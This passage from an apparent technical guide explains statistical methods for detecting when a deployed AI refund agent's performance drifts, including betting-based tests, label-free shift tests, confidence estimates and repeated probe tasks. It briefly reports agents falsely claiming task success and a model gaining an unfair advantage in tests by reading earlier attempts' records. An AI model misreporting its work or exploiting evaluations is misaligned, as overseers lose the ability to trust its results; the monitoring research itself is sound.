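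Sequential methods take account of that overlap, as a betting game shows. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that the agent's error rate is 30%, not 20%. Each wrong outcome multiplies her money by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5, and each right one multiplies it by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875. If the true rate is 20%, the game is fair, since 0.20 × 1.5 + 0.80 × 0.875 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying one's money by c in a fair game is at most 1/c. A shop that raises an alarm when the gambler reaches $100 therefore has at most a 1% risk of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks. If the true rate is 30% from the start, she typically reaches $100 after about 160 tasks.

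But if the agent works normally for 1,000 tasks first, she loses almost all her money and needs about 1,080 more tasks after the change to reach $100. Change detectors avoid this by restarting the bet. Adding up the logarithms of her gains and losses, and resetting the total to zero whenever it turns negative, gives a form of CUSUM. But a detector that restarts forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so its users can only control the average time between false alarms.

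### Alarms only for harmful changes

Many changes in an agent's work do no harm and need no alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the risk (the average loss, which here is the error rate) has risen by more than a tolerated amount ε. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Before release, use labelled cases to compute an upper bound U on the normal risk.
2. After release, update a lower bound L on the current risk whenever new labels arrive. L comes from a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a chosen probability.
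3. Raise an alarm when L > U + ε.

If the true risk never exceeds the tolerated level, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. If the risk changes gradually, the test applies to its average since release.

Experiments by Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate that how an image change looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it harms a model. They trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested it on blurred, shifted or scribbled-over ones, tolerating a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate before an alarm. Only shifting the digits within the image consistently caused an alarm, although a person would probably find that change the least disturbing. On photographs with artificial fog, only the densest fog consistently raised the error rate enough to cause one.

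For the refund agent, this caution would delay the alarm considerably. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 labelled cases left a margin of about 2.5 points between the estimated normal risk and U. With a similar margin and a tolerance of 5 points, the shop's alarm line would be 27.5%. Even a one-time test would need about 1,300 outcomes to establish that an error rate of 30% is above that line, and bounds that hold at all times need more. Averaging since release adds to the delay. After 1,000 normal tasks, the agent would have to work at a 30% error rate for another 1,000 before the average passed the tolerated 25%.

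Later work makes these tests faster by restarting them. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses such a method to detect harmful changes and shows that the expected delay before detection is shorter when the loss increases more.

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) use a different version of the betting game, in which the gambler bets on conformal p-values. They score each new case by how strange it is, for example by the distance between the prediction and the true value. The case's p-value is roughly the share of reference cases with a score at least as high. While nothing changes, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If large errors become more common, so do small p-values, and a gambler who bets on small p-values gets richer. The record of her money is called a conformal test martingale, after the martingale, the mathematical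 model of a fair game.

A harmless change in the mix of cases can also disturb the p-values, so *WATCH* gives more weight to reference cases that resemble the current ones. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If only the main martingale raises an alarm, the likely cause is concept drift. If both do, the mix of inputs has probably changed too much for the weights to correct.

In tests on medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, *WATCH* detected concept drift after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537, 603 and 803, with the same 1% risk of ever raising a false alarm. The gap is much smaller when both methods restart, with averages of 102, 156 and 143 cases for *WATCH* and 111, 154 and 193 for the other test. The weights made almost no difference to detection speed, so their main benefit is to prevent unnecessary alarms. Prinster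 and colleagues corrected their central theorem, which lacked a necessary condition in early versions of the paper, but they report that this does not affect the experiments.

### A comparison of ten detectors

In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) compared ten detectors, including the four described above, on 16 data streams with known change points. Some streams were artificial and others came from real recordings of insects. A simple model predicted each label from similar recent cases, and the detectors monitored its errors. The researchers ran the model in nine configurations, which gave more than a thousand combinations of detector, stream and configuration. They kept every detector at its default settings.

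An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of cases after a change. Further alarms in that period counted neither for nor against the detector. The overall score was

(share of changes detected) × (1 − share of alarms that were false) × (1 − delay as a share of the longest permitted delay)

Detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones. A high overall score did not guarantee good results on every measure, because detectors traded off missed changes, false alarms and delay.

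In a smaller test, Iovine and colleagues used one stream and changed only the model whose errors the detectors monitored. DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms with one model and 1,408 with another, and its combined score went from the best of the three detectors tested to the worst. *Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems* (2022) reports a similar result on electricity prices, where DDM gave no false alarms with three types of model but had a 100% false-positive rate with two others. A detector's record with one agent is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform with another.

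A local change, which affects only some cases, can be very subtle and hard to detect, yet still reduce accuracy on those cases, as Aguiar and Cano (2023) point out in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*. A change to the whole distribution is often less subtle. Aguiar and Cano tested nine detectors on 2,760 artificial problems, including some in which the change affected only one class or part of a class. For an agent, a local change might be a new rule for one product. The overall error rate would dilute its effect, just as it diluted the effect of Anthropic's routing error.

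In all of these benchmarks, the model gives one answer per case and the correct answer is available immediately afterward. Researchers have also tried such detectors on language-model dialogues, but agents differ from the benchmark models in ways that affect the statistics.

### Labels that arrive late or never

A shop may need weeks to find out whether a parcel was lost. If it checks 50 tasks a day, the 363 tasks DDM needs take about a week. If each label arrives 30 days after the decision, the alarm comes around day 37. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method accepts late labels without raising more false alarms, but it can't detect a capability loss before the labels show it.

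Some labels never arrive, and the missing ones may differ from the rest. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but few complain when it wrongly pays one. If the shop shortens its return window from 30 days to 14 and the agent keeps applying the old rule, the resulting mistakes are all wrongly paid refunds, so an error rate based on complaints wouldn't rise. Detectors that use only the inputs need no labels, but they can't show whether the agent's work got worse.

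*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many from another model. Suppose a judge model marks 30% of unlabelled tasks as wrong. On tasks with true labels, it marks 28% as wrong when 22% actually are. The judge overstates errors by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 24%. The correction is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge saves little time.

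In Zhang and colleagues' language-model test, each time step provided one true label and 15 unlabelled questions. Harder questions began at step 200, and the average risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and a test that used only true labels raised one at about step 530. With a stronger judge, the alarm still did not come until about step 450. Zhang and colleagues also generally allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm, which is high for a service that runs continuously.

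An agent's own report is a poor substitute for a true label. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) searches 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, a successor to *τ-bench*, for cases where the agent claimed success but the database showed failure. These false claims made up 3% of failures on telecom tasks, but 45–48% in areas where only the agent could use the tools. Language models were also poor judges of these runs, and simple classifiers based on word frequencies caught four to eight times as many false claims as the best of them for the same amount of human review.

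Software can label some outcomes immediately. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) recalculated the total an agent reported from the tool results it received. This caught 60% of failures, or 96% when the program also confirmed that the agent had made every required tool call. There were no false positives in 63 successful runs. But such a check only compares the agent's work with the data and rules it was given, so it would accept a refund under the old 30-day rule.

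Partial labels also slow a detector. If a check catches 60% of the refund agent's failures both before and after the change, a rise from 20% to 30% appears as a rise from 12% to 18%. DDM's delay then grows from about 363 tasks to about 580. If the change causes only failures that the check misses, DDM won't detect it.

### One label for a whole run

A classifier makes one decision per label, but a refund agent may take six steps before anyone can judge the result. The final label doesn't show which step went wrong or how much the agent's performance on that step has declined.

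Suppose five of the steps each succeed 97% of the time and the sixth, a tool call, succeeds 99% of the time. If any failed step ruins the run, 15% of runs fail. If a fault lowers the tool call's success rate to 90%, 23% of runs fail. A gambler who knows the size of the change but sees only whether each run succeeded typically needs about 220 runs to turn $1 into $100. If she sees whether each tool call succeeded, she needs about 32.

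Labels for steps are hard to define, though, because an agent may recover from a failed call or use a different but equally good sequence. An alarm based on steps alone could therefore go off when the agent's success rate hasn't changed.

### Tasks that depend on one another

Errors in an agent's work often come in groups. One customer may send several related requests, or a wrong note in the agent's memory can spoil many later tasks. In Anthropic's routing fault, a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay on it. The detectors' usual calculations assume that outcomes are independent, as do Podkopaev and Ramdas, although they allow the error rate to drift.

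If tasks come in groups of 10, with a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same group, the variance of the average is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times what the usual formula gives. If the agent hasn't changed, the average of independent outcomes has about a 0.13% chance of exceeding a limit of three standard deviations at any one check. For the grouped outcomes, the chance is about 1.5%, eleven times as high.

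The shop can reduce these false alarms by treating each conversation or day as one observation. It then has fewer observations, and a day's average can still depend on the day before if the same memory or server fault persists overnight.

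## Drift detectors that work without knowing the right answers

A shop may wait weeks for a verified outcome, but it can record every request, decision and reply immediately. Two families of methods need only these records. The first compares recent inputs or outputs with a reference sample from when the agent worked well. The second estimates accuracy from the model's confidence.

### Comparing two samples

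Statisticians call the first kind of comparison a two-sample test. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%, the difference is treated as a shift.

For a single number, such as the amount a customer wants back, a common choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. F_old(z) is the share of old requests with an amount of z or less, and F_new(z) is the same share for new requests. The statistic is the largest gap between them:

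D = max over all z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 62% of the old requests were for $50 or less, but only 50% of the new ones are, and the gap is smaller at every other amount. Then D = 0.12. With 1,000 requests in each sample, the limit at the 5% level is about 0.061, so the test detects a shift. With 100 in each, the limit is about 0.19, and the same gap could easily be due to chance.

Outputs that fall into categories need a different test, usually chi-squared, which compares how often each category occurs. If the agent used to pay 700 of 1,000 requests, refuse 200 and pass 100 to staff, and now pays 650, refuses 250 and passes on 100, the statistic is 7.4, above the limit of 6.0. The agent almost certainly refuses more often than before, but the test can't tell whether it should. (The same statistics can help to show whether a provider has exchanged the model.)

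### Turning text into numbers

Software first has to convert a customer's message into a vector, which is a list of numbers. An embedding model does this so that texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that lie close together. The two embedding models in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) produce 384 and 1,024 numbers per text.

One option is to run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each of the 384 numbers. At the 5% level, that would give about 19 false alarms on average when nothing has changed, so the permitted risk again has to be divided among the tests. With equal shares (the Bonferroni correction), a test raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.00013. With 1,000 texts in each sample, this raises the limit for D from 0.061 to about 0.098.

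The other option is to compare whole vectors. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts with a measure of similarity between two vectors x and y:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

Here ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the vectors, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The statistic is then

MMD² = (average similarity of two old texts) + (average similarity of two new texts) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new text)

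If the texts come from the same distribution, the three averages are almost equal and the result is close to zero. If they are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To check whether that is unusual, the software mixes all the texts, splits them at random into two groups and calculates MMD² again. If only 3 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.4%.

MMD compares every pair of texts, so ten times as many texts take about a hundred times as long. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) propose a faster test that counts how many reference texts have another reference text as their nearest neighbour. With 1,000 texts in each sample and no shift, the expected count is about 500, and it rises if the new texts lie elsewhere. They applied the test to a language model's hidden states, the vectors a model computes internally, to find answers that strayed from the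 documents the model had received. They report that it was competitive with MMD. A business that uses a model through an API usually can't read hidden states and has to use a separate embedding model.

The choice of vectors affects which changes a test can detect. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* compares how much human and language-model writing changes over time. Human writing changed more in about 68–80% of comparisons using sentence embeddings, but in only 22–26% using vectors based on word frequencies. An embedding may also give almost the same vector to a return request made on day 13 and one made on day 15, although only the first falls within a 14-day return window. It would be better to test the number of days directly.

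Real user requests shift over time and differ between places. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, compared samples of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million queries that people sent to OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They used MAUVE, an embedding-based score that is close to 1 for similar samples and close to 0 for very different ones. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts and 0.05 between prompts from different places.

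They also trained small language models on one group of prompts and tested them on a second group against models trained on that second group. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models that hadn't been trained on the test group lost 73% of comparisons on average. Two equally good models would each lose up to half of their comparisons, so this isn't a 73% fall in accuracy. The result comes from models of 7 to 14 billion parameters trained on these prompts, so it may be weak evidence about a shop's agent built on a large general model.

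### How many cases a shift test needs

In *Failing Loudly*, the best-known comparison of such tests, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) changed the test images in sets of handwritten digits and small photographs in known ways. They added noise, rotated or zoomed the images, removed examples of one class, or altered pixels to fool the classifier. They varied the strength of most changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. The tests then received between 10 and 10,000 new images, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

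The researchers also varied what the tests compared. Some tests compared raw pixels, and others compared the output of an image classifier trained on the original data, either its probabilities for all ten classes or only its predicted class. A third method trained a new classifier to tell old images from new ones and checked whether it did better than chance on images not used in training. The table shows the share of simulated shifts each method detected.

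| What the test compares | 100 new images | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier's probabilities, one class at a time | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Classifier's final answers | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Compressed images, with MMD | 43% | 61% | not tested |
| New classifier for old against new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier's probabilities worked best overall, even with the strict Bonferroni correction. Its final answers were much less informative, which is a problem for anyone who can log only whether an agent paid or refused. With 1,000 images and the best method, the tests detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. They detected 54% of shifts that affected only 10% of the images.

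Rabanser and colleagues left language data for future work. An agent also has no fixed list of classes with a probability for each. However, a shop could use the model's probabilities for "pay", "refuse" and "pass to staff" if the provider reveals them.

### Shifts that do no harm

A detected shift may not reduce a model's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of objects taken from angles between 0 and 175 degrees and tested it on the same objects from 180 to 355 degrees. The drift tests correctly reported a shift, but the classifier was just as accurate. The researchers also found a highly statistically significant but harmless shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right.

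A busy service will have this problem constantly. With 100,000 requests in each sample, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov limit falls to 0.006, so a change of less than one percentage point in the share of small refunds is enough to trigger an alarm. A shop that starts selling in Canada or adds a line of shoes will also get new kinds of messages, which can trigger an alarm even if the agent handles them well. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) points out that such alarms waste labelling effort, because someone has to check whether performance fell.

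Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to do that check with fewer labels. The classifier that separates old from new images also ranks the new ones by how unusual they are, so staff can label the most unusual and test the model on those. In their experiments, this took one label for every 100 to 1,000 images. The model's accuracy on these unusual images can serve as a warning sign but not as an estimate of overall accuracy, because most images may be ordinary.

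### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The second family of detectors tries to estimate how often the model is right, which is more useful to know. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes average thresholded confidence (ATC). ATC needs one set of labelled tasks from before the change and a confidence score for each task, such as the probability the model assigns to its answer.

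Suppose the refund agent got 800 of 1,000 labelled tasks right. The shop sets a confidence threshold so that 200 of those tasks, or 20%, fall below it. It then applies the same threshold to 1,000 new tasks without labels. If 27% fall below, the estimated accuracy is 73%. With that many tasks, chance typically moves the 27% by about 1.4 points, so the drop from 80% is probably not noise.

The 200 tasks below the threshold don't have to be the 200 wrong ones. Perhaps 130 of them are wrong and 70 are right. Then another 70 wrong answers must lie above the threshold, and the two kinds of mistake cancel out. In general,

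estimated error rate − true error rate = (share of tasks right but below) − (share of tasks wrong but above)

On the old tasks, the threshold makes the number of wrong answers above it equal to the number of right answers below it. The estimate for new tasks is correct only if these two numbers remain equal. For example, if 270 of 1,000 new tasks fall below the threshold, the estimated accuracy is 73%. But if 70 of those 270 answers are right and 120 of the 730 answers above the threshold are wrong, the true accuracy is 68%.

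The model's probabilities therefore don't need to be accurate in themselves, as they do for the simpler method of using average confidence as the estimated accuracy. The next table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy in tests by Garg and colleagues, who first calibrated the models by adjusting their probabilities to fit the original data.

| Data | Average confidence | ATC |
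|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) with natural changes | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Toxic and harmless online comments | 11.0 | 7.1 |
| Photographs of living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Photographs of living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 11.4 |

ATC was better in every row, but both methods failed on new kinds of cases. An error of 11 points would hide the refund agent's fall from 80% to 73%. For the two text datasets, Garg and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained to classify texts.

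### Detectron and the Suitability Filter

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) uses disagreement between classifiers instead of confidence. Its method, Detectron, trains additional classifiers that must agree with the deployed one on its training data but disagree with it as much as possible on the new cases. If this is easy, the training data do little to determine the answers on the new cases, and the deployed model shouldn't be trusted on them. To measure normal disagreement, Detectron repeats the procedure 100 times on unseen cases from the old data. It raises an alarm if disagreement on the new cases is higher than in 95% of those runs.

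Detectron can detect shifts from very few new cases. With 10, the better of its two versions detected 35% of shifts in photographs, 97% in tissue images from different hospitals and 45% in heart-disease records from different countries. The best of seven other methods detected 33%, 42% and 15%. With 50 cases, Detectron detected 92%, 100% and 100%. All three shifts were known to lower accuracy, so these figures don't show how often Detectron would raise an alarm about a harmless shift.

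D3M, the method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025), also measures disagreement but is designed to ignore harmless shifts. It doesn't need the training data after deployment, though its detection rates varied more from run to run. Its tests used artificial data, images and health records. Detectron in particular would be hard to apply to a refund agent, because the shop would have to train several new versions of the language model, which a company that rents its model usually can't do.

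*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) estimates a deployed classifier's accuracy without retraining it. The method computes 12 signals from the classifier's output for each case, such as its highest probability and the gap between its two best answers. A simple statistical model, trained on labelled cases from before the change, turns these signals into a probability that the answer is right. The average of these probabilities is the estimated accuracy.

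The final step starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. The filter returns "suitable" only if the data make such a fall unlikely. Otherwise, including when there are too few cases, it returns "inconclusive". An ordinary drift test starts from the assumption that nothing has changed, so it raises no alarm when there are too few cases.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images with a margin of zero. In about 8,400 of them, accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, and the filter never returned "suitable". It made a few mistakes on smaller falls, and it sometimes returned "inconclusive" when accuracy had risen by up to 3 points. The experiments reused 46 portions of the data and three trained models in different combinations, so the perfect record on larger falls comes from far fewer than 8,400 independent cases.

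The guarantee behind the filter requires that its estimates are still accurate on the new data, which nobody can confirm without labels. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend labelling a small sample from time to time and correcting the margin:

m′ = m + Δ_test − Δ_new

Each Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy. Suppose the shop tolerates a 3-point fall in accuracy, and the estimate is exact on the old data but is 85% on new tasks where the true accuracy is 80%. Then m′ = 3 + 0 − 5 = −2, so the estimate for new tasks must be at least 2 points higher than for the old ones before the filter can approve the agent. Pouget and colleagues didn't make this correction in their main experiments. They also limit the method to classifiers, covariate shift and users who don't try to deceive it.

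### Confidence scores from language models

All three methods were designed for classifiers and tested mainly on them. Recent work on language models focuses more on whether the models produce the confidence scores that such methods would need.

Operators can ask a model how sure it is of its answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 leading models using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. A model that guessed at random among four answers and always stated 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Several models did worse than this baseline despite reasonable accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

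ATC still works when a model is always too confident by the same amount, but it needs many different confidence levels. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), stated confidence ranks cases surprisingly well but is far too coarse for precise thresholds. If the refund agent never states a confidence between 85% and 90%, and 12% of its tasks are at 85% or lower while 31% are at 90% or lower, no threshold puts 20% of tasks below it. Asking the model several times gives finer scores, but it requires several calls per case and sometimes made results worse for models that were already strong.

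Token probabilities are finer-grained, but they depend on the surrounding text. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the context in which they measured its probability. This changed the gap in calibration error between token probability and stated confidence by 0.287 on average, about as much as the gap itself (0.304). A new system prompt could therefore shift the refund agent's confidence without changing its decisions. The shop would then have to set the ATC threshold again with labelled tasks.

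Some detectors also become less reliable when the questions change. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) compares average token probability with separate models trained to predict whether an answer will be right. The trained predictors had learned which kinds of question were easy, which did not transfer to new questions. Average token probability was at least as good on familiar questions and substantially better on new ones.

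*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests its method on languages that were not used for calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08 with the method, compared with 0.14 for plain token probabilities. But one variant that had done well on familiar data did worse than plain token probabilities when it was calibrated on one set of maths problems and tested on another. Good calibration is therefore weak evidence that a method will stay calibrated after a change.

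Agents' long tasks create another problem for detectors that rely on a model's confidence. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) asks four open models for their confidence after each step of a solution. At the first wrong step, their average confidence that the solution was still on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more in only 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in under 2% for the other three. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. But if an agent's confidence barely changes when it makes mistakes, a rise in mistakes will barely change an estimate based on that confidence.

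Agreement between several answers or models is another possible signal, but it can fail in the same way. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) notes that under a shift, agreement may rise even while the answers are consistently wrong.

### When an estimate without labels is valid

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabeled data under every kind of shift. Even someone who knows everything about the old tasks and the exact distribution of new requests can't find an arbitrary model's accuracy without further assumptions that determine the correct outcomes for those requests.

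Covariate shift is one such assumption. If the correct outcome for each request is the same as before, and every kind of new request also occurred in the old sample, the shop can reweight its old results. In the gift-season example, the shop could calculate the new success rate of 77.5% this way, without any new labels. If customers start asking about gift cards, which the old sample doesn't contain, the shop has no old results to reweight for those requests.

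A different estimate is possible under label shift. In the lost-parcel example, suppose the tracking record is unclear for 20% of honest claims and 40% of dishonest ones. At first, half of all claims are honest, so 30% of records are unclear. If the agent pays when the record is clear and refuses when it is unclear, it is right in 60% of cases. Later, the share of unclear records drops to 24%.

If this drop comes from label shift, 80% of claims are now honest and the agent's accuracy has risen to 72%. If it comes from covariate shift, a claim with a given record is as likely to be honest as before, and accuracy has fallen to 59.4%. The records are identical in both cases, so the shop needs outside information, such as the fact that it has changed its courier, to decide which estimate to use.

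The courier's reliability is an unobserved variable because it appears nowhere in the text the agent reads. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) treats changes in such variables as a separate part of distribution shift and argues that they can distort both the evaluation and the training of language models.

### Why concept drift can be invisible

The covariate shift and label shift assumptions both restrict how the correct outcomes can change. A short proof shows that, without such a restriction, an agent can lose much of its capability while every record looks normal.

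Let x be the request with its order data, a the agent's decision and reply, c the agent's confidence, and y the correct outcome. The agent never sees y. Suppose P(y|x) changes while P(x) and the agent stay the same.

1. A detector without labels has only x, a and c, whose joint distribution is P(x, a, c) = P(x) × P(a, c | x).
2. P(x) stays the same by assumption. P(a, c | x) depends only on the agent, so it stays the same too.
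3. Therefore P(x, a, c) stays the same, and so does the distribution of any statistic calculated from these records.
4. The probability of an alarm is then exactly the probability of a false alarm. A test with a 5% false-alarm risk has 5% power, however many tasks it uses.

The success rate can still fall, because it depends on how often a matches y.

Suppose the refund agent decides 90% of requests correctly, and a quarter of all requests are valid claims made between day 15 and day 30. The shop cuts its return window to 14 days but forgets to update the agent. The agent still pays 90% of those claims, so it is now right only on the 10% it refuses. Its success rate falls to 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. The requests, the share of refunds and the agent's confidence have not changed, so ATC's estimate stays at about 90%.

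*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) simulates this situation. In both areas it covers, pure concept drift caused no change at all in any label-free measure in any period. This was inevitable because the inputs and the model stayed the same.

The proof also applies to a second language model used as a judge if it reads only the request and the reply. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) describes using such a judge as a standard way to assess language models without labels. A judge that still has the 30-day policy will approve the same refunds as before. Giving it the new policy would let it catch the errors, but only by supplying information about the correct outcome.

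In practice, inputs often change along with the rules. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that label-free detectors of concept drift depend on this. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) calls the combination "mixture drift" and notes that a detector without labels can find it, but not a change in the correct outcomes alone. The alarm may come when the agent's performance is already recovering, though. Once customers learn about the 14-day window, those with older purchases may stop asking for refunds. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on days since delivery would then detect a shift just as the agent's success rate was climbing back to 90%.

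## Repeating a fixed set of test tasks

A shop that writes its own test cases doesn't have to wait for labels. It can invent a customer, an order and a request, decide in advance what the agent should do, and send the same request to the deployed agent every day. These probe tasks measure the agent's success rate directly, but only on the work the shop thought to test.

### Choosing the tasks

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes two kinds of test set. A capability set contains tasks the agent often fails, and developers use it to look for improvement. A regression set contains tasks the agent has mastered. The agent's success rate on these should be close to 100%, so a fall suggests that something has broken. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a good start, because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Mature agents may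 need larger and harder sets.

A few easy tasks are enough to detect a large fault. Suppose the refund agent normally gets each of 20 simple date checks right 99.5% of the time. The chance of two or more failures in one run is under 0.5%. If a fault cuts the success rate to 80%, two or more checks will fail in 93% of runs.

Some probes should be requests that the agent ought to refuse. If every probe were a valid claim, an agent that paid everyone would score 100%. Anthropic also advises teams to write each task so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and to keep a reference solution that passes the grader. Its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive harness, the model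 scored 95%.

A single overall score shows little about what has changed. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (2026), Mullen and Gunderman describe developers who see a composite score move by a few points without knowing why, and they recommend tests of specific behaviours. The shop could group its probes by capability, such as finding the right order, counting days, calculating amounts and refusing invalid claims. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Chishti and Oyinloye organise tests by the risks of a particular deployment and report exploratory evidence that such tests can reveal losses that overall scores miss.

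Separate scores also help when the mix of requests changes, as in the gift-season example. The overall score on a fixed set of probes would stay the same, but the shop could weight its scores for easy and hard requests by their new shares of traffic.

### Testing the agent that customers use

The shop should keep its test setup constant, including the mock database, the test computer, the grader and any language model that plays the customer. It should leave the agent as customers find it. Each task should start from a clean copy of the setup, because leftover files can make several tasks fail together or help the agent. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the records of earlier attempts.

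Even the test computer's memory can affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested the same Claude model and harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six different resource limits. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Raising the limits to as much as three times the recommended resources mainly prevented crashes and barely changed the success rate. Above that level, the agent could use methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, and solved more tasks.

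Probes should go through the same app, default settings and type of account as customers' requests. The three Claude Code faults of 2026 didn't affect the API, so probes sent through the API would have missed all of them. Anthropic has also noticed, without measuring it formally, that success rates vary over the day, probably because of traffic, so probes run only at night might miss a problem that customers have every afternoon.

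Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* recommends running the tests on a schedule and after every change to the agent's configuration, and turning each incident into a new test. Scheduled runs are necessary because, as Chishti and Oyinloye point out, providers can update a hosted model without changing its version name.

### The exact one-sided McNemar test

Suppose the shop runs 500 probes at release and the same 500 a month later. The agent solves 400 the first time (80%) and 384 the second (76.8%), a fall of 3.2 percentage points.

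| | Solved a month later | Failed a month later |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved at release** | 370 | 30 |
| **Failed at release** | 14 | 86 |

The 456 tasks with the same result both times don't show whether the agent got better or worse. The other 44 flipped, 30 from pass to fail and 14 from fail to pass. If the agent hasn't changed, a flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is therefore the chance of at least 30 heads in 44 tosses, which is 0.011.

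In general, with b newly failed tasks and c newly solved ones,

p = sum over k from b to b + c of C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted this test from one that the statistician McNemar published in 1947. It is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities themselves instead of an approximation, and one-sided because it looks only for losses.

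If the shop treated the two results as separate samples, it would get a p-value of about 0.11 and probably dismiss the fall as chance. That calculation allows for one set of tasks being harder than the other, but here the tasks are the same. Pairing the results by task reduces the standard error of the difference from about 2.6 points to 1.3.

The test also works on groups of tasks. Suppose 40 of the 500 tasks require the agent to count days, and an update lowers the number it solves from 38 to 28, with 11 newly failed and 1 newly solved. Of the other 460 tasks, 20 are newly failed and 20 newly solved. The p-value is about 0.11 for the whole set but 0.003 for the date tasks. If the shop tests ten groups and divides a 5% risk of a false alarm evenly among them, the limit for each group is 0.005, and the date tasks are still below it.

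### Can the test detect a drop of 0.3%?

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested the method on language models that engineers had altered to run faster or use less memory. The models answered up to 25,282 benchmark questions. The table shows some of the results, with p-values for all the questions together.

| Model and change | Change in accuracy | Questions that flipped | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
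| Llama 8B, same setup run again | +0.02 points | 1.3% | 0.63 |
| Llama 8B, different type of chip | +0.14 | 2.7% | 0.92 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit numbers (FP8) | +0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention memory | −0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention memory | −0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |
| Mistral 24B, 4-bit weights | −0.87 | 10.6% | 0.00001 |

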